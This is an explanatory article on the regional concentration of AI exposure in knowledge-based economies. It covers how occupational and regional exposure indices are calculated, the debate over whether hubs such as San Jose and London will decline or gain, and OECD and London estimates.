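# Regional concentration of AI exposure and the risk to knowledge-based economies

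## The argument that knowledge-based regions are at risk

Generative AI, best known through the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text, computer code, images or analysis on request. Office workers also spend much of their time producing text, code and analysis. Their work is concentrated in a limited number of metropolitan areas and a few small countries, which earn much of their income from banking, software, law, consulting, research and administration. Economists, think tanks and city governments disagree about how AI will affect these places. Some expect them to decline as steel and car towns did in the late twentieth century, while others expect them to pull further ahead of everywhere else.

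### Basic terms

Exposure is the degree to which current AI could speed up, change or do the tasks in a job. It does not measure whether the job will disappear. A translator's job has high exposure, while a roofer's has very little. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), a report from Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University in Massachusetts, defines exposure as how reachable a job is by AI, "not necessarily how replaceable it is". A region's exposure is the average exposure of its jobs, or the share of its jobs above some threshold. A town with many accountants therefore scores higher than one that depends on a meatpacking plant.

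AI can automate a task by doing it in place of a worker, or augment the worker by helping them do it. Software that checks a contract and sends the client a finished list of risks automates a lawyer's review, while software that marks doubtful clauses for the lawyer to decide on augments it. Most exposed jobs will probably see some of each, and neither determines how many workers a firm will employ. If lawyers work twice as fast, each might take on twice as many clients, or the firm might need only half as many lawyers. Economists call it displacement when people lose jobs or hours because AI does work that employers used to pay them for.

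Knowledge-intensive jobs consist mainly of handling information, analysis, writing, code or expert judgement. An insurance underwriter has such a job, but a care worker does not, because she spends most of the day with the people in her care, even though she also fills in records. A knowledge-based economy is a place where these jobs provide an unusually large share of employment and income. London is a clear example. Brown reports in *AI will be big in London* that 31% of the capital's jobs are in three sectors: finance and insurance, information and communication, and professional and technical services (which include scientific work). That is almost twice the share across the UK.

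Researchers usually work with local labour markets, areas within which most people both live and work, because people who depend on these jobs can live outside the city where the jobs are. Someone who commutes from Hoboken, New Jersey, to a bank in Manhattan belongs to New York's labour market. If the bank lets her go, shops in Hoboken will lose some of her spending.

Her job also brings income into the region from outside, because the bank's clients are all over the world. Economists call this tradable work. A Hoboken barber, by contrast, cuts the hair of people who live nearby, so his income depends on what they earn.

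### Why office work, and why now

Earlier machines did best at work that people could specify in advance. An industrial robot welds the same seam all day because an engineer programmed the path, and payroll software gets the deductions right because a programmer wrote down the tax rules. These machines could take over assembly-line work and much of the filing and bookkeeping, but they were little use for writing a legal brief. Much of the routine work was in smaller places. Brookings' *The geography of generative AI’s workforce impacts* reports that earlier automation disrupted small, less-educated communities in the American South and industrial Midwest more than large, information-oriented cities, which tended to benefit.

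Unlike earlier software, language models learn from enormous quantities of text and code, so developers don't have to write out the rules for a good memo or a working program. Software can therefore take on research, analysis, drafting and coding, even though these tasks don't follow a fixed routine. It can also deliver the results through a computer, without any physical machinery to move around or handle objects. Roofing and nursing still require physical work in a particular place, and robots have not advanced as far as language models.

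Forecasts of AI's regional effects reversed within a few years. In *AI and American Dynamism*, Brent Orrell (2025) compares two Brookings studies. The first, from 2019, used data from 1980 to 2016 to project the effects of AI on 800 occupations up to 2030, and warned that rural areas would be hurt most. The newer one lists San Jose, San Francisco and New York among the most exposed places. Orrell, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, doesn't blame the forecasters, because the technology changed after they made their projections. It could change again, which is a reason to treat any current map of exposure as provisional.

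By late 2026 the leading systems work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks on a computer instead of answering one question at a time. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a model that can fill in online forms, update customer records, research a subject and draft the summary, and analyse data. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include assignments in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take a professional several hours, and the leading model scores about 75%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI the regular work of their own research organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked it by the standards they apply to people. The two best models averaged 65%. AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt by a colleague.

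A score of two-thirds on a task does not mean that a model can do two-thirds of a job, since someone still has to find and fix what is missing. Models also remain weak on the hardest professional work. In *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which drew problems from fields including chip design, finance and law, the best model scored only 12%.

### The five premises

The case that AI will harm knowledge-based regions needs each of the following to be true:

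1. AI can do much knowledge work.
2. That work clusters in certain places.
3. Exposure will reduce the demand for labour in those places.
4. The lost jobs will pull down the rest of the local economy.
5. People and places will adjust too slowly to avoid lasting harm.

The first premise is that AI's work is reliable and cheap enough for employers to prefer it, which good test scores alone don't establish. The second is that exposure differs enough between regions to matter. If every region had the same exposure, AI might still cause a great deal of unemployment, but the problem would be national rather than regional.

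The third premise concerns how employers will respond to what AI could do. For example, a Boston fund company with ten analysts might find that AI lets six of them do the work of ten. If clients want no more analysis than they already buy, the company cuts four jobs. If cheaper analysis brings in enough new clients, it keeps all ten analysts and may hire more. People who worry about knowledge regions expect something closer to the first outcome. Digital Planet's researchers argue that even AI that augments workers leads to fewer jobs, because a firm that gets more out of its existing staff has less reason to recruit, and junior posts are the first to go.

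The same result could occur even if the profession as a whole does not shrink. Firms and workers are more productive near many others in the same field, partly because they pick up know-how from the people around them. Economists call this effect agglomeration. Goff argues in *Cities sell knowledge AI sells it* that AI supplies much of this know-how to anyone, anywhere, and so weakens the reason to pay big-city rents. He doesn't expect the advantage of cities to vanish, but if he is right, Boston could lose analysts even while the number employed worldwide grows.

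The fourth premise extends the harm from analysts to the people whose jobs depend on their spending. Angelo (2026), in *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*, uses the urban coffee shop to illustrate this. An analyst's salary comes from clients elsewhere, and she spends a good part of it locally on lunch, rent, childcare and the dentist. If she loses her salary, local businesses lose that spending. A region's local multiplier is the number of other local jobs it gains or loses with each tradable job, and the fourth premise is, in effect, that this number is large for knowledge work.

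Concentration makes the problem worse. *AI versus the China Shock*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organisation, explains why, although its general conclusion is reassuring. Americans lose roughly 30 million jobs to layoffs and business closures every year, even outside recessions, and unemployment stays low because other firms are hiring. But a loss that is large relative to the local economy is harder to absorb. Local spending falls, which hurts firms unconnected to the original shock, and a central bank that sets interest rates for the whole country can do little for a single city.

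The fifth premise is that a region will take too long to recover from a deep slump, even though workers can retrain, move away or commute further and new firms can take over the empty offices. The main evidence for this comes from the history of factory regions, especially the "China shock", the loss of American manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) found that employment in the affected places came back after 2010, mostly through people who had been too young to work when the shock hit.

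Because the conclusion needs all five premises, it is less certain than any one of them. For illustration, someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, granting the ones before it, should give the whole argument about 33% (0.8⁵). Weaker conclusions can still hold if a later premise fails. If the first three hold and the fourth fails, the analysts suffer but the coffee shop does not. If only the fifth fails, the region has some bad years and then recovers.

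### Who makes the argument

This argument's most committed advocate is Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School and head of Digital Planet. He calls the exposed metropolitan areas "Wired Belts", after the Rust Belt of declining industrial cities in the American Midwest and Northeast, and his centre publishes an index of the jobs it expects each of them to lose. He told Angelo that displaced professionals could also be a strong political force, since they write well and know how to reach their congressman. In *The 1970s gave us industrial decline. A.I. could bring something worse*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) warns that cities may be underestimating AI, as manufacturing towns once failed to see the threat from new technology.

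AFP's *AI risks 'mass unemployment' in London* (2026) reported in January that the city's mayor, Sadiq Khan, had warned of a danger of "an era of mass unemployment", with London especially exposed because of its finance, professional and creative jobs. By July he had softened his position, and in Mayor of London's *Mayor backs £30m investment to help London shape the future of work* (2026) he accepted the recommendations of a taskforce that did not think a "jobs apocalypse" was inevitable. He also complained that the debate had become too polarised.

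The economists Scott Abrahams and Frank Levy only partly support this argument. Jayakumar (2024), in *How A.I. Could Reshape the Economic Geography of America*, reproduces the summary of their paper, which finds that language models will affect highly educated coastal metros most and uses the decline of American manufacturing after 1980 to predict what will follow. According to Rochester Beacon's *Rochester and the looming disruption of artificial intelligence* (2025), they expect an effect on nearly 20% of the workforce, but they also expect displaced graduates to move to smaller, less exposed cities such as Rochester, New York, and Savannah, Georgia. This outcome would be much milder than a second Rust Belt, because some struggling cities would gain as some expensive ones lost, and many of the displaced workers would recover.

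### The rival view

Opponents of this argument mostly accept the first two premises but disagree with the third. They argue that if AI makes knowledge workers more productive, the places with the most knowledge workers should gain the most, because their firms can offer more for the same price, win clients from elsewhere and expand. In their view, places with little exposure are the ones to worry about because they have less to gain.

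Orrell adds a reason to think the gap would reinforce itself. Where many people use AI at work, they experiment and learn from each other, an agglomeration effect that in this case favours big cities. In places with few users, entrepreneurs find fewer suitable recruits and ambitious young people have another reason to leave. Goff and Orrell thus start from the same mechanism but make opposite predictions. *AI will deepen regional inequality* (2026), from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, also expects major cities with strong professional services to benefit while smaller and industrial regions see limited gains, with job losses confined to particular professions. *Job Creation and Local Economic Development 2024* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, likewise forecasts wider gaps in income and productivity between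 urban and rural areas. It bases this partly on past automation, which the OECD links to regional productivity growth. The OECD finds little evidence that this automation led to mass job destruction, although some regions did lose jobs.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees the China shock as a reason for optimism about AI. He argues that cheaper Chinese components made American manufacturers more productive and, according to Angelo, cites a 50% rise in real manufacturing value between 2001 and 2024. He expects AI to make the firms that use it more productive too. However, his figure measures national output, which can rise while factory towns lose jobs.

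EIG is optimistic for a different reason, which does not depend on exposed places booming. Its analysts argue that exposure to AI is more evenly spread than exposure to Chinese imports was, and that the exposed workers and places are better educated and so better able to recover. They therefore dispute the second and fifth premises.

Brookings holds that exposed metros may see both the largest gains and the heaviest displacement. "Both things can be true", says Mark Muro, a co-author of the study, in Route Fifty's *‘Not your parents’ automation’*. Digital Planet itself expects AI to raise local output and tax revenue while households lose wages, so a forecast that a region will "gain" means little unless it specifies whether output, the number of jobs or a typical resident's pay will rise. Prospects also differ among workers. The London taskforce found that just over half of the capital's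 employment is in occupations with relatively high exposure and an above-average capacity to adapt. It also counted around 600,000 Londoners, many of them in clerical and administrative jobs, whose work is highly exposed and who would find it harder to adapt.

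## How a region's exposure is calculated

Almost every estimate of a region's exposure is calculated in the same three steps. Researchers rate how much AI could help with each task in a job, then average those ratings into a score for the occupation. Finally, they average the occupation scores across the region, weighted by the number of people who work in each occupation there. Researchers disagree about the task ratings and about how well an average describes a region.

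### From tasks to a region

The task lists usually come from O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It breaks roughly 900 to 1,000 occupations down into about 19,000 tasks. Once researchers have rated the tasks and given each occupation a score, usually between 0 and 1, the regional figure is

regional exposure = Σ (jobs × score) ÷ Σ jobs

where Σ means adding up over every occupation in the region.

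Digital Planet uses Abilene, Texas, as its example. The city has 50 chief executives, an occupation that the centre scores at 0.63, so they contribute 50 × 0.63 = 31.5. Doing the same for every other occupation and adding up the results gives 31,890.5. Abilene has 63,940 workers in occupations with a score, so its exposure is 31,890.5 ÷ 63,940 = 0.50. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to 141 countries.

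Abilene's 0.50 is an average of occupation scores and does not mean that AI could do half of Abilene's work. Its meaning depends on what the occupation scores measure, such as the 0.63 for chief executives, and researchers build these scores in very different ways.

### How researchers score occupations

The most widely used score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), by a team based mostly at OpenAI. They asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for a task without making the result worse. A task gets 1 if a chatbot alone would be enough, 0.5 if extra software would have to be built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double.

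Suppose a job has two core tasks and two minor ones. A chatbot halves the time for one core task and doesn't help with the other, while both minor tasks would need extra software. If core tasks count double and tasks that need extra software get half credit, the score is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 6 = 0.50. With no credit for tasks that need extra software, it would be 0.33, and with full credit, 0.67. The share of American workers with at least half of their tasks exposed was about 3% with no credit, 19% with half credit and 49% with full credit.

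Both people and GPT-4 did the rating. The people were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed OpenAI's models, so they knew the technology better than they knew most of the jobs. They often rated a general activity without seeing which occupation it belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both an online merchant and a casino cashier who hands over money in person.

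Felten, Raj and Seamans took an older approach that starts from abilities instead of tasks. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes their survey of 2,000 Americans, who judged whether each of ten AI applications could be used for each of 52 human abilities. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO), gives oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness as examples of these abilities. An occupation gets a high score if it depends heavily on abilities close to those of AI. Felten and his colleagues standardised the results for 774 occupations, so a score of zero means average exposure rather than none. These scores work for ranking places, but they don't show what share of anyone's work AI could speed up.

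Digital Planet combines these two scores with a third, a pre-ChatGPT rating of how suitable each job is for machine learning. A statistical procedure sets the weights at about 46% for Eloundou and colleagues, 36% for machine-learning suitability and 18% for Felten. Many occupations lack one or two of the scores, in which case Digital Planet shifts the missing weight to those that remain. Abilene's average therefore mixes jobs measured in different ways, and it can only be compared with other places' averages on the same index.

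The ILO's own index, by Gmyrek and colleagues, starts with a survey of workers. According to Murugan and colleagues, 1,640 people judged how far AI could automate 2,861 tasks sampled from a Polish list of almost 30,000. Experts reviewed the answers, and the team trained a model on them to predict scores for the remaining tasks. The index then sorts occupations into four bands of increasing exposure, as Aix-Marseille University explains in a summary. Workers know what their jobs involve, but the ILO warns in its brief that they often misjudge the technology out of fear or unfamiliarity, which is a good reason to have experts check their answers.

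Other researchers measure exposure by what people already use AI for. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) built an exposure score from conversations with Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) set out the formula in *Who Counts as Exposed?*. A task scores above zero only if it appears at least 100 times in the usage data and Eloundou and colleagues had given it at least 0.5. A task that the 2023 raters scored below 0.5 therefore gets zero, however often people now use Claude for it. Among tasks that score above zero, the score is higher where Claude tends to do the task outright than where it helps a person do it.

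Microsoft's measure has no such filter. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed 200,000 American conversations with its Copilot chatbot from the first nine months of 2024. A work activity counts if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. Its score is how often the AI completed the task multiplied by how often it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. This score is then weighted by the activity's importance to each occupation. The resulting occupation scores correlate at 0.73 with those of Eloundou and colleagues. They depend strongly on the 0.05% cut-off, so Tomlinson and colleagues recommend using them to compare occupations, not as absolute levels.

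Data on actual use is better evidence than raters' guesses, but the users of one chatbot are not a random sample of workers. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compares Claude use in each occupation with official forecasts of its job growth. The relationship was positive in data from December 2024, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and clearly negative by February 2026. Occupations are very unlikely to have changed that much in fourteen months, so much of the shift probably reflects changes in who used Claude and what they used it for.

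Unlike these methods, the OECD's 2026 AI Exposure Measure compares what current AI can do with what each occupation requires and adds up the gaps, so a small total gap means high exposure. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists the nine domains compared, which include language, problem-solving and social interaction, but also vision, manipulation and robotics. Office and administrative support has the smallest total gap. More surprisingly, production work comes next, followed by food preparation and serving.

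Production and food jobs are among the least exposed on Eloundou and colleagues' scale. *Occupational Exposure to Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Third Federal Reserve District* (Scavette, Jenkins and Ding, 2025), a study of the area around Philadelphia, reports median scores of 0.065 for production occupations and 0.116 for food occupations. The OECD measure probably rates these jobs as more exposed because it adds its gaps together, so a job that demands little judgement or conversation can have a small total gap even if robots are still clumsy at the physical part. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* notes that a data entry clerk and a warehouse worker may both score as highly exposed, but to quite different technologies. A map based on the OECD measure could show factory towns as exposed, while a map based on language models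 alone would show them as safe.

### What the newer scores change

Much regional work still measures exposure to the AI of 2023 or earlier. The instructions for Eloundou and colleagues' raters described public tools that then ran on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Scavette and colleagues use the resulting scores, Digital Planet gives them the largest weight in its blend, and Anthropic uses them as a filter in its usage score. The OECD's regional map of generative AI is also based on the abilities of ChatGPT 3.5, as Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues note in an OECD chapter on local labour markets. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that researchers should treat old scores as dated measurements and repeat them regularly.

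Although AI has improved greatly since 2023, newer exposure scores are not always higher. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) finds that the level of exposure depends on when it is measured, in a way consistent with exposure rising as AI improves. Mouchel and colleagues had seven AI models rate 18,796 tasks, assuming a system that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. The average score was 0.465, compared with 0.348 in the 2023 ratings. They then gave the same models news and research about each task and facts about the workplace, and told them to base the rating on whichever part of the task takes the most time. The average fell to 0.311, below the 2023 figure.

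Better AI raised the estimate, but looking more closely at the work lowered it by more. Exposure scores for individual occupations changed a lot. In the version that Mouchel and colleagues also adjusted to fit observed Claude use, court reporters dropped from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89.

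The credit given for software that nobody has built yet affects the results even more than the choice of model does. Using the 2023 ratings, Mouchel and colleagues counted the Americans in occupations with a score above 0.5 and got 5.5 million with no credit for such software, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. Which figure is right depends on whether the user wants to know about exposure today or in a few years' time, so further evidence about AI could not settle it.

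The choice of rater also affects the scores. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Yin and colleagues gave the 2023 instructions to three newer models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold across the models. The reason is hard to find because most published scores don't include an explanation of how the rater reached them, which *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) calls "blackbox" measurement.

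Exposure indices differ much less in how they rank occupations than in the levels of exposure they assign. Mouchel and colleagues' adjusted index and the 2023 scores put occupations in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Most of this agreement comes from distinguishing office work from physical work, which is easy, so the high correlation is limited support for comparing regions. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) found a similar correlation between its own index and the 2023 scores, but the correlation fell to about 0.4 when the paper excluded physical tasks.

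Mouchel and colleagues found a similar result with a different test. They looked only at tasks that the 2023 raters had considered feasible for AI, and measured how often a score ranked a task people use Claude for above one they don't. Random guessing would rank the pair correctly half the time. The 2023 scores were correct 54% of the time, and the new ones between 64% and 67%.

All the scores based on language models will show that a banking centre is more exposed than a farming county, but they are much less reliable for comparing a city of lawyers and fund managers with a town of call centres and back offices. The two newest measures differ on this comparison. Mouchel and colleagues' adjusted index raises law, business and finance above their 2023 scores and lowers office support, while the OECD finds AI closest to office support and furthest from work that needs judgement and responsibility.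 If the OECD is right, the most exposed places may be those with routine administrative jobs rather than the elite knowledge hubs at the centre of the argument about decline.

### Averages and thresholds

The share of jobs above an exposure threshold is easier to explain to a mayor than average exposure, but it can depend heavily on where the threshold is set.

Two hypothetical regions have 100 workers each. Region A has 40 analysts, 30 clerks and 30 carers. Region B has 10 analysts, 20 clerks and 70 carers. Analysts have an exposure score of 0.6, clerks 0.5 and carers 0.1. Region A's average exposure is (40 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 0.42, and the same calculation gives 0.23 for region B.

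| Measure | Region A | Region B | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average exposure | 0.42 | 0.23 | 1.8 times |
| Share of jobs scoring at least 0.5 | 70% | 30% | 2.3 times |
| Share of jobs scoring at least 0.55 | 40% | 10% | 4 times |

Each region's mix of jobs is the same in every row of this table. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.55 removes the clerks from both counts, so region A goes from a little over twice as exposed as B to four times as exposed. But the gap in percentage points shrinks from 40 to 30, so an author could use the same change to argue that the regions are further apart or closer together.

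This can easily happen with real data, because large occupations have scores close to commonly used thresholds. Scavette and colleagues count an occupation as exposed if its score is in the top quarter of all occupations. The most common exposed job in the Philadelphia area is general office clerk, with 51,570 workers and a score of exactly 0.500. A cut-off of 0.51 would exclude all of them. The OECD's regional map counts workers as highly exposed if AI could do more than 50% of the tasks in their occupation, so it groups a job at 49% with jobs that have little exposure, such as roofing.

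A rule that counts occupations as exposed if their scores are in the top quarter can show which regions are more exposed than others, but not whether exposure is growing. If AI improved and every score doubled, the same occupations would still be in the top quarter, and a region's exposed share would not change.

### Measures based on industries

Barreto and colleagues use two measures of regional vulnerability that economists had long before they had AI scores for occupations. Both start from industries.

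The Krugman index measures how unusual a region's mix of industries is. It is half the sum of the differences, ignoring sign, between each industry's share of jobs in the region and its share elsewhere in the country. Halving the sum avoids counting a job in the "wrong" industry twice, as a surplus in one industry and a shortage in another.

In an example from Barreto and colleagues, a region's specialities provide 40% of its jobs but only 20% of jobs in the rest of the country. All other industries provide the remaining 60% in the region and 80% elsewhere. The index is ½ × (0.4 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.2, so a fifth of the region's workers would have to change industry for its industry mix to match the rest of the country's. The average across the countries they study is also about 0.2, and the most specialised regions reach 0.5 or more.

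A region with a high value depends heavily on a few industries, but those industries may or may not be at risk. A steel town and a banking city can have the same index. If regions A and B made up an entire country and their three occupations were industries, both would score 0.4, although A's average exposure to AI is nearly twice B's.

The shift-share measure adds the missing information about what is happening to each industry:

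regional exposure to a shock = Σ (industry's share of local jobs in a base year × national change in that industry)

Barreto and colleagues measure exposure to trade using the rise between 2000 and 2007 in the share of each industry's market that went to imports from China and from Central and Eastern Europe. If this share rose by 20 percentage points in textiles and stayed the same in every other industry, a town with 30% of its jobs in textiles would have an exposure of 0.3 × 20 = 6, and a town with 5% would have an exposure of 1. The job shares come from before the shock because, with later figures, a town whose mills had already closed would seem to have had no exposure.

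To measure exposure to technology, Barreto and colleagues replace imports with the number of patents in digital technologies relevant to each industry between 2012 and 2021. This measure is less precise for office work because an industry contains many kinds of job, such as analysts and branch cashiers in banking. They partly address this by making separate estimates for routine manual occupations and for all others.

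The usual AI average is also a shift-share measure, with occupations in place of industries and AI scores in place of the national change. It is much weaker evidence of a shock than the import version, because an AI score is mostly a judgement about what could happen, whereas the rise in imports from China by 2007 had already happened and was publicly recorded.

### Weak points of the regional average

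The formula gives every accountant in a country the same score, whether she audits hedge funds in Manhattan or visits farmers in Nebraska to help with their books. People with the same job title do different things in richer and poorer countries, and *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) corrects for this using worker surveys from 53 countries. The regional formula has no similar correction for differences within a country. If people in big cities spend more of the same job on writing and analysis, and people in small towns spend more of it with other people, the usual maps understate the gap in exposure between big cities and small towns.

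Most scores start from American task lists, which researchers elsewhere have to match to their own job classifications. Lund and colleagues cite a Danish study that could include only occupations with a clear American equivalent.

Averaging has a deeper problem, which is that it treats tasks as though each could speed up independently. Murugan and colleagues mention this among the main criticisms of exposure. If a planning officer's reports take a day to write and her site visits and hearings take two weeks, AI that drafts the report in an hour hardly increases the number of cases she can finish. In another job with the same average score, AI might remove the slow step, and output could double. Mouchel and colleagues' rule about the most time-consuming part handles this problem within a task, but they still average across the tasks in a job.

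The effect of AI also depends on which tasks it takes over, so two occupations with the same exposure score could fare differently. Scavette and colleagues summarise an argument by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that the expertise a task requires matters more than the number of tasks exposed. Navigation software took over the expert part of taxi driving, so more people could do the job and pay tended to fall. When software takes over the simple parts of proofreading, the remaining work is more specialised, which can mean higher pay but fewer jobs.

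The formula weights occupations by their number of workers, but a region's economy depends on pay. Murugan and colleagues report that white-collar workers make up 61% of employment in the United States but earn 74% of all wages, while in India they make up 14% and earn 30%. Suppose that analysts in regions A and B earn $100,000, clerks $45,000 and carers $35,000. Weighting by pay raises A's average exposure from 0.42 to 0.50 and B's from 0.23 to 0.30. The gap between the regions barely changes, but A's analysts, who hold 40% of its jobs, earn 63% of its pay. The pay-weighted average is better for questions about local spending or tax revenue.

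Counting workers by where they live instead of where they work can change the result even more. Suppose that 20 of region A's analysts commute in from B, and 20 of B's carers commute in from A. Average exposure is still 0.42 in A and 0.23 in B by workplace, but it is 0.32 and 0.33 by residence, so the gap almost disappears and B is slightly ahead. Commuting zones, one kind of local labour market, largely avoid this problem, and Barreto and colleagues use them where they can. The problem remains in figures for single boroughs or counties, and for small administrative regions next to a large city.

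American job counts also leave out most of the self-employed, as Eloundou and colleagues point out about their own data. This probably makes places with many freelance writers, designers and consultants look less exposed than they are.

All of these scores describe jobs as they are now, and the ILO brief explains why they can overstate or understate the risk to workers. People may keep doing a task that AI can do because wages are low and the software is expensive, or because regulations require a person. Workers may also lose their jobs because their tasks become unnecessary, even if AI cannot do them. Typewriter mechanics, for example, lost their work because offices stopped using typewriters, even though computers could not clean typebars or repair ribbon mechanisms.

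## Which regions and cities have the most exposed work

In nearly all recent maps, the most exposed places are technology and finance centres such as San Jose, Seattle and London, along with some much smaller university and defence towns. The maps differ in how much more exposed these places are than the rest, and because they count different things, percentages from different maps usually can't be compared.

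### The United States

The 2025 map in Brookings' *The geography of generative AI’s workforce impacts will likely differ* combines Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings with local job counts for 738 occupations. Exposure is 43% in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, and 31% in Las Vegas. San Francisco, New York, Washington and Durham, North Carolina, also rank high, while Toledo, Ohio, and Fort Wayne, Indiana, rank low. At the county level, exposure is around 40% or more in Santa Clara County (San Jose), King County (Seattle) and New York County (Manhattan), and below 30% in some small rural counties.

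Brookings describes the 43% as the share of San Jose's workers who could see AI change at least half of their tasks. But its method note describes calculating average exposure, not counting the workers above a threshold. The ranking of places would probably be much the same either way, but the percentages are less reliable.

Average exposure is only slightly higher in urban counties than in rural ones. Brookings puts it at 35% in the 821 most urban counties and 30% in 1,053 rural ones. The range within California alone is wider, from 42.8% in Santa Clara County to 26.7% in mountainous Mono County. Most American metros are not technology or finance hubs, which keeps the urban average close to the rural one.

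Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found a similar pattern in job adverts. It rated almost 2,900 skills by how much generative AI could change the way people perform them, then calculated the share of skills in each sector that AI could transform at least partly. To score each metro, it weighted the sectors by their share of local adverts over the year to May 2026. San Jose's score of 59 means AI could at least partly transform 59% of the skills in a typical local advert. Seattle scores 57, Washington 54, San Francisco 53 and Austin 52. Homosassa Springs, Florida, and Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, score lowest, at about 40, and many of their adverts are for jobs in manufacturing, healthcare and retail.

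The average exposure score across all 386 metros is 44, and the tenth-highest is about 49. The other 376 metros fall between 40 and 49, while the top ten are spread over another ten points. The argument about decline depends on exposure differing enough between regions to matter. On this evidence it does for a handful of hubs, but a gap of two or three points between ordinary cities is unlikely to determine which of them prospers.

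Scores based on job adverts also depend on which employers are hiring. If San Jose's software firms stopped recruiting but kept all their staff, the city's score would fall even though the work done there had not changed.

Two of Indeed's top ten, Lexington Park, Maryland, and Huntsville, Alabama, are not known for technology. Lexington Park scores about 50, level with Los Angeles, and Huntsville about 49, level with New York. Lexington Park has a naval air station where the US military tests new technology, and Huntsville has a large aerospace research industry. Employers in both places advertise mostly for engineers, scientists and other technical staff, whose skills Indeed rates as highly exposed. A small town with a military base can therefore have a knowledge-based economy. Demand for such a town's work probably depends more on defence budgets than on commercial clients, so the same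 exposure could have different consequences there than in San Jose.

### The OECD's regional estimates

The widest comparison comes from the OECD's *Beyond automation* (2024), which covers regions in 36 countries. It also starts from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, but it counts the workers whose occupations are above a threshold. There are two thresholds, 20% and 50% of tasks, and two assumptions about software, which together give four very different answers for the OECD as a whole:

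| Share of tasks that AI could at least halve the time for | Chatbot alone ("now") | Chatbot plus added software ("now or in the near future") |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20% ("exposed") | 26% of workers | 70% of workers |
| Over 50% ("highly exposed") | 1% of workers | 39% of workers |

Both columns are based on the same AI, ChatGPT 3.5 or similar, so the added software alone raises the highly exposed share from 1% to 39%.

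The OECD's two most quoted regional results correspond to different cells of this table. The first, that 32% of urban workers and 21% of non-urban workers are exposed, uses the lower threshold and the chatbot alone. On that measure, regions range from 13% to 48%. The second, a range from 16% in Guerrero, a state in southern Mexico, to 77% in Greater London, uses the higher threshold and assumes the added software. London's 77% is therefore not comparable with the urban average of 32%.

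In 2026, Barreto and colleagues republished the 2024 estimate, which ranges from 16% to 77%. Their note gives the 50% threshold and mentions ChatGPT 3.5 but doesn't explain that the estimate also assumes added software, so a reader could conclude that ChatGPT 3.5 alone could speed up most of the work of three-quarters of Londoners. Developers have since built much of the software that was hypothetical when the OECD made the estimate, including the agents now on sale. The estimate is therefore probably closer to describing the present than it was in 2024, although the task ratings behind it date from 2023.

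City AM also presented the figure as a forecast of job losses, although the OECD was not predicting any. Its article *London workers most exposed to AI jobs cull* reported that nearly four in five London jobs were highly exposed.

On average, the share of workers who are highly exposed is 1.6 times as large in a country's most exposed region as in its least exposed region. The gap is widest in Colombia, where Bogotá's share is more than three times La Guajira's. The OECD attributes most of these differences to the mix of industries in each region. In the European Union, almost 97% of workers in finance and insurance could be highly exposed once the added software exists, compared with 7% in agriculture.

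AI exposure varies less among European cities than among European rural areas. The highly exposed share, again with added software, ranges from 53% in Romania's cities to 64% in Sweden's, excluding Spain, which has the least exposed cities, and Luxembourg, which has the most. The rural share varies by 31 percentage points, from a low in Romania to a high in the Netherlands. The gap between city and countryside is close to 35 points in Romania but under 8 in Belgium. Where office work has already spread into villages and small towns, AI exposure is less concentrated in big cities.

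### London in detail

London has the most detailed study of any city. In *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence*, a working paper for the Greater London Authority, Dwan-O'Reilly (2026) applied the ILO's index to London and found that 46% of its workers, almost 2.4 million people, are in exposed occupations, compared with 38% across the UK. London is the most exposed UK region, followed by its neighbours, the South East and the East of England.

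This 46% is far below the OECD's 77% because the ILO index measures how far the AI of early 2025 could automate tasks, whereas the OECD measures whether AI and added software could halve the time needed for most of a job. Work that still needs a person can meet the OECD's test much more easily. Dwan-O'Reilly also reports a figure of 77%, but it is the exposed share of workers in two industries: finance and insurance, and information and communication.

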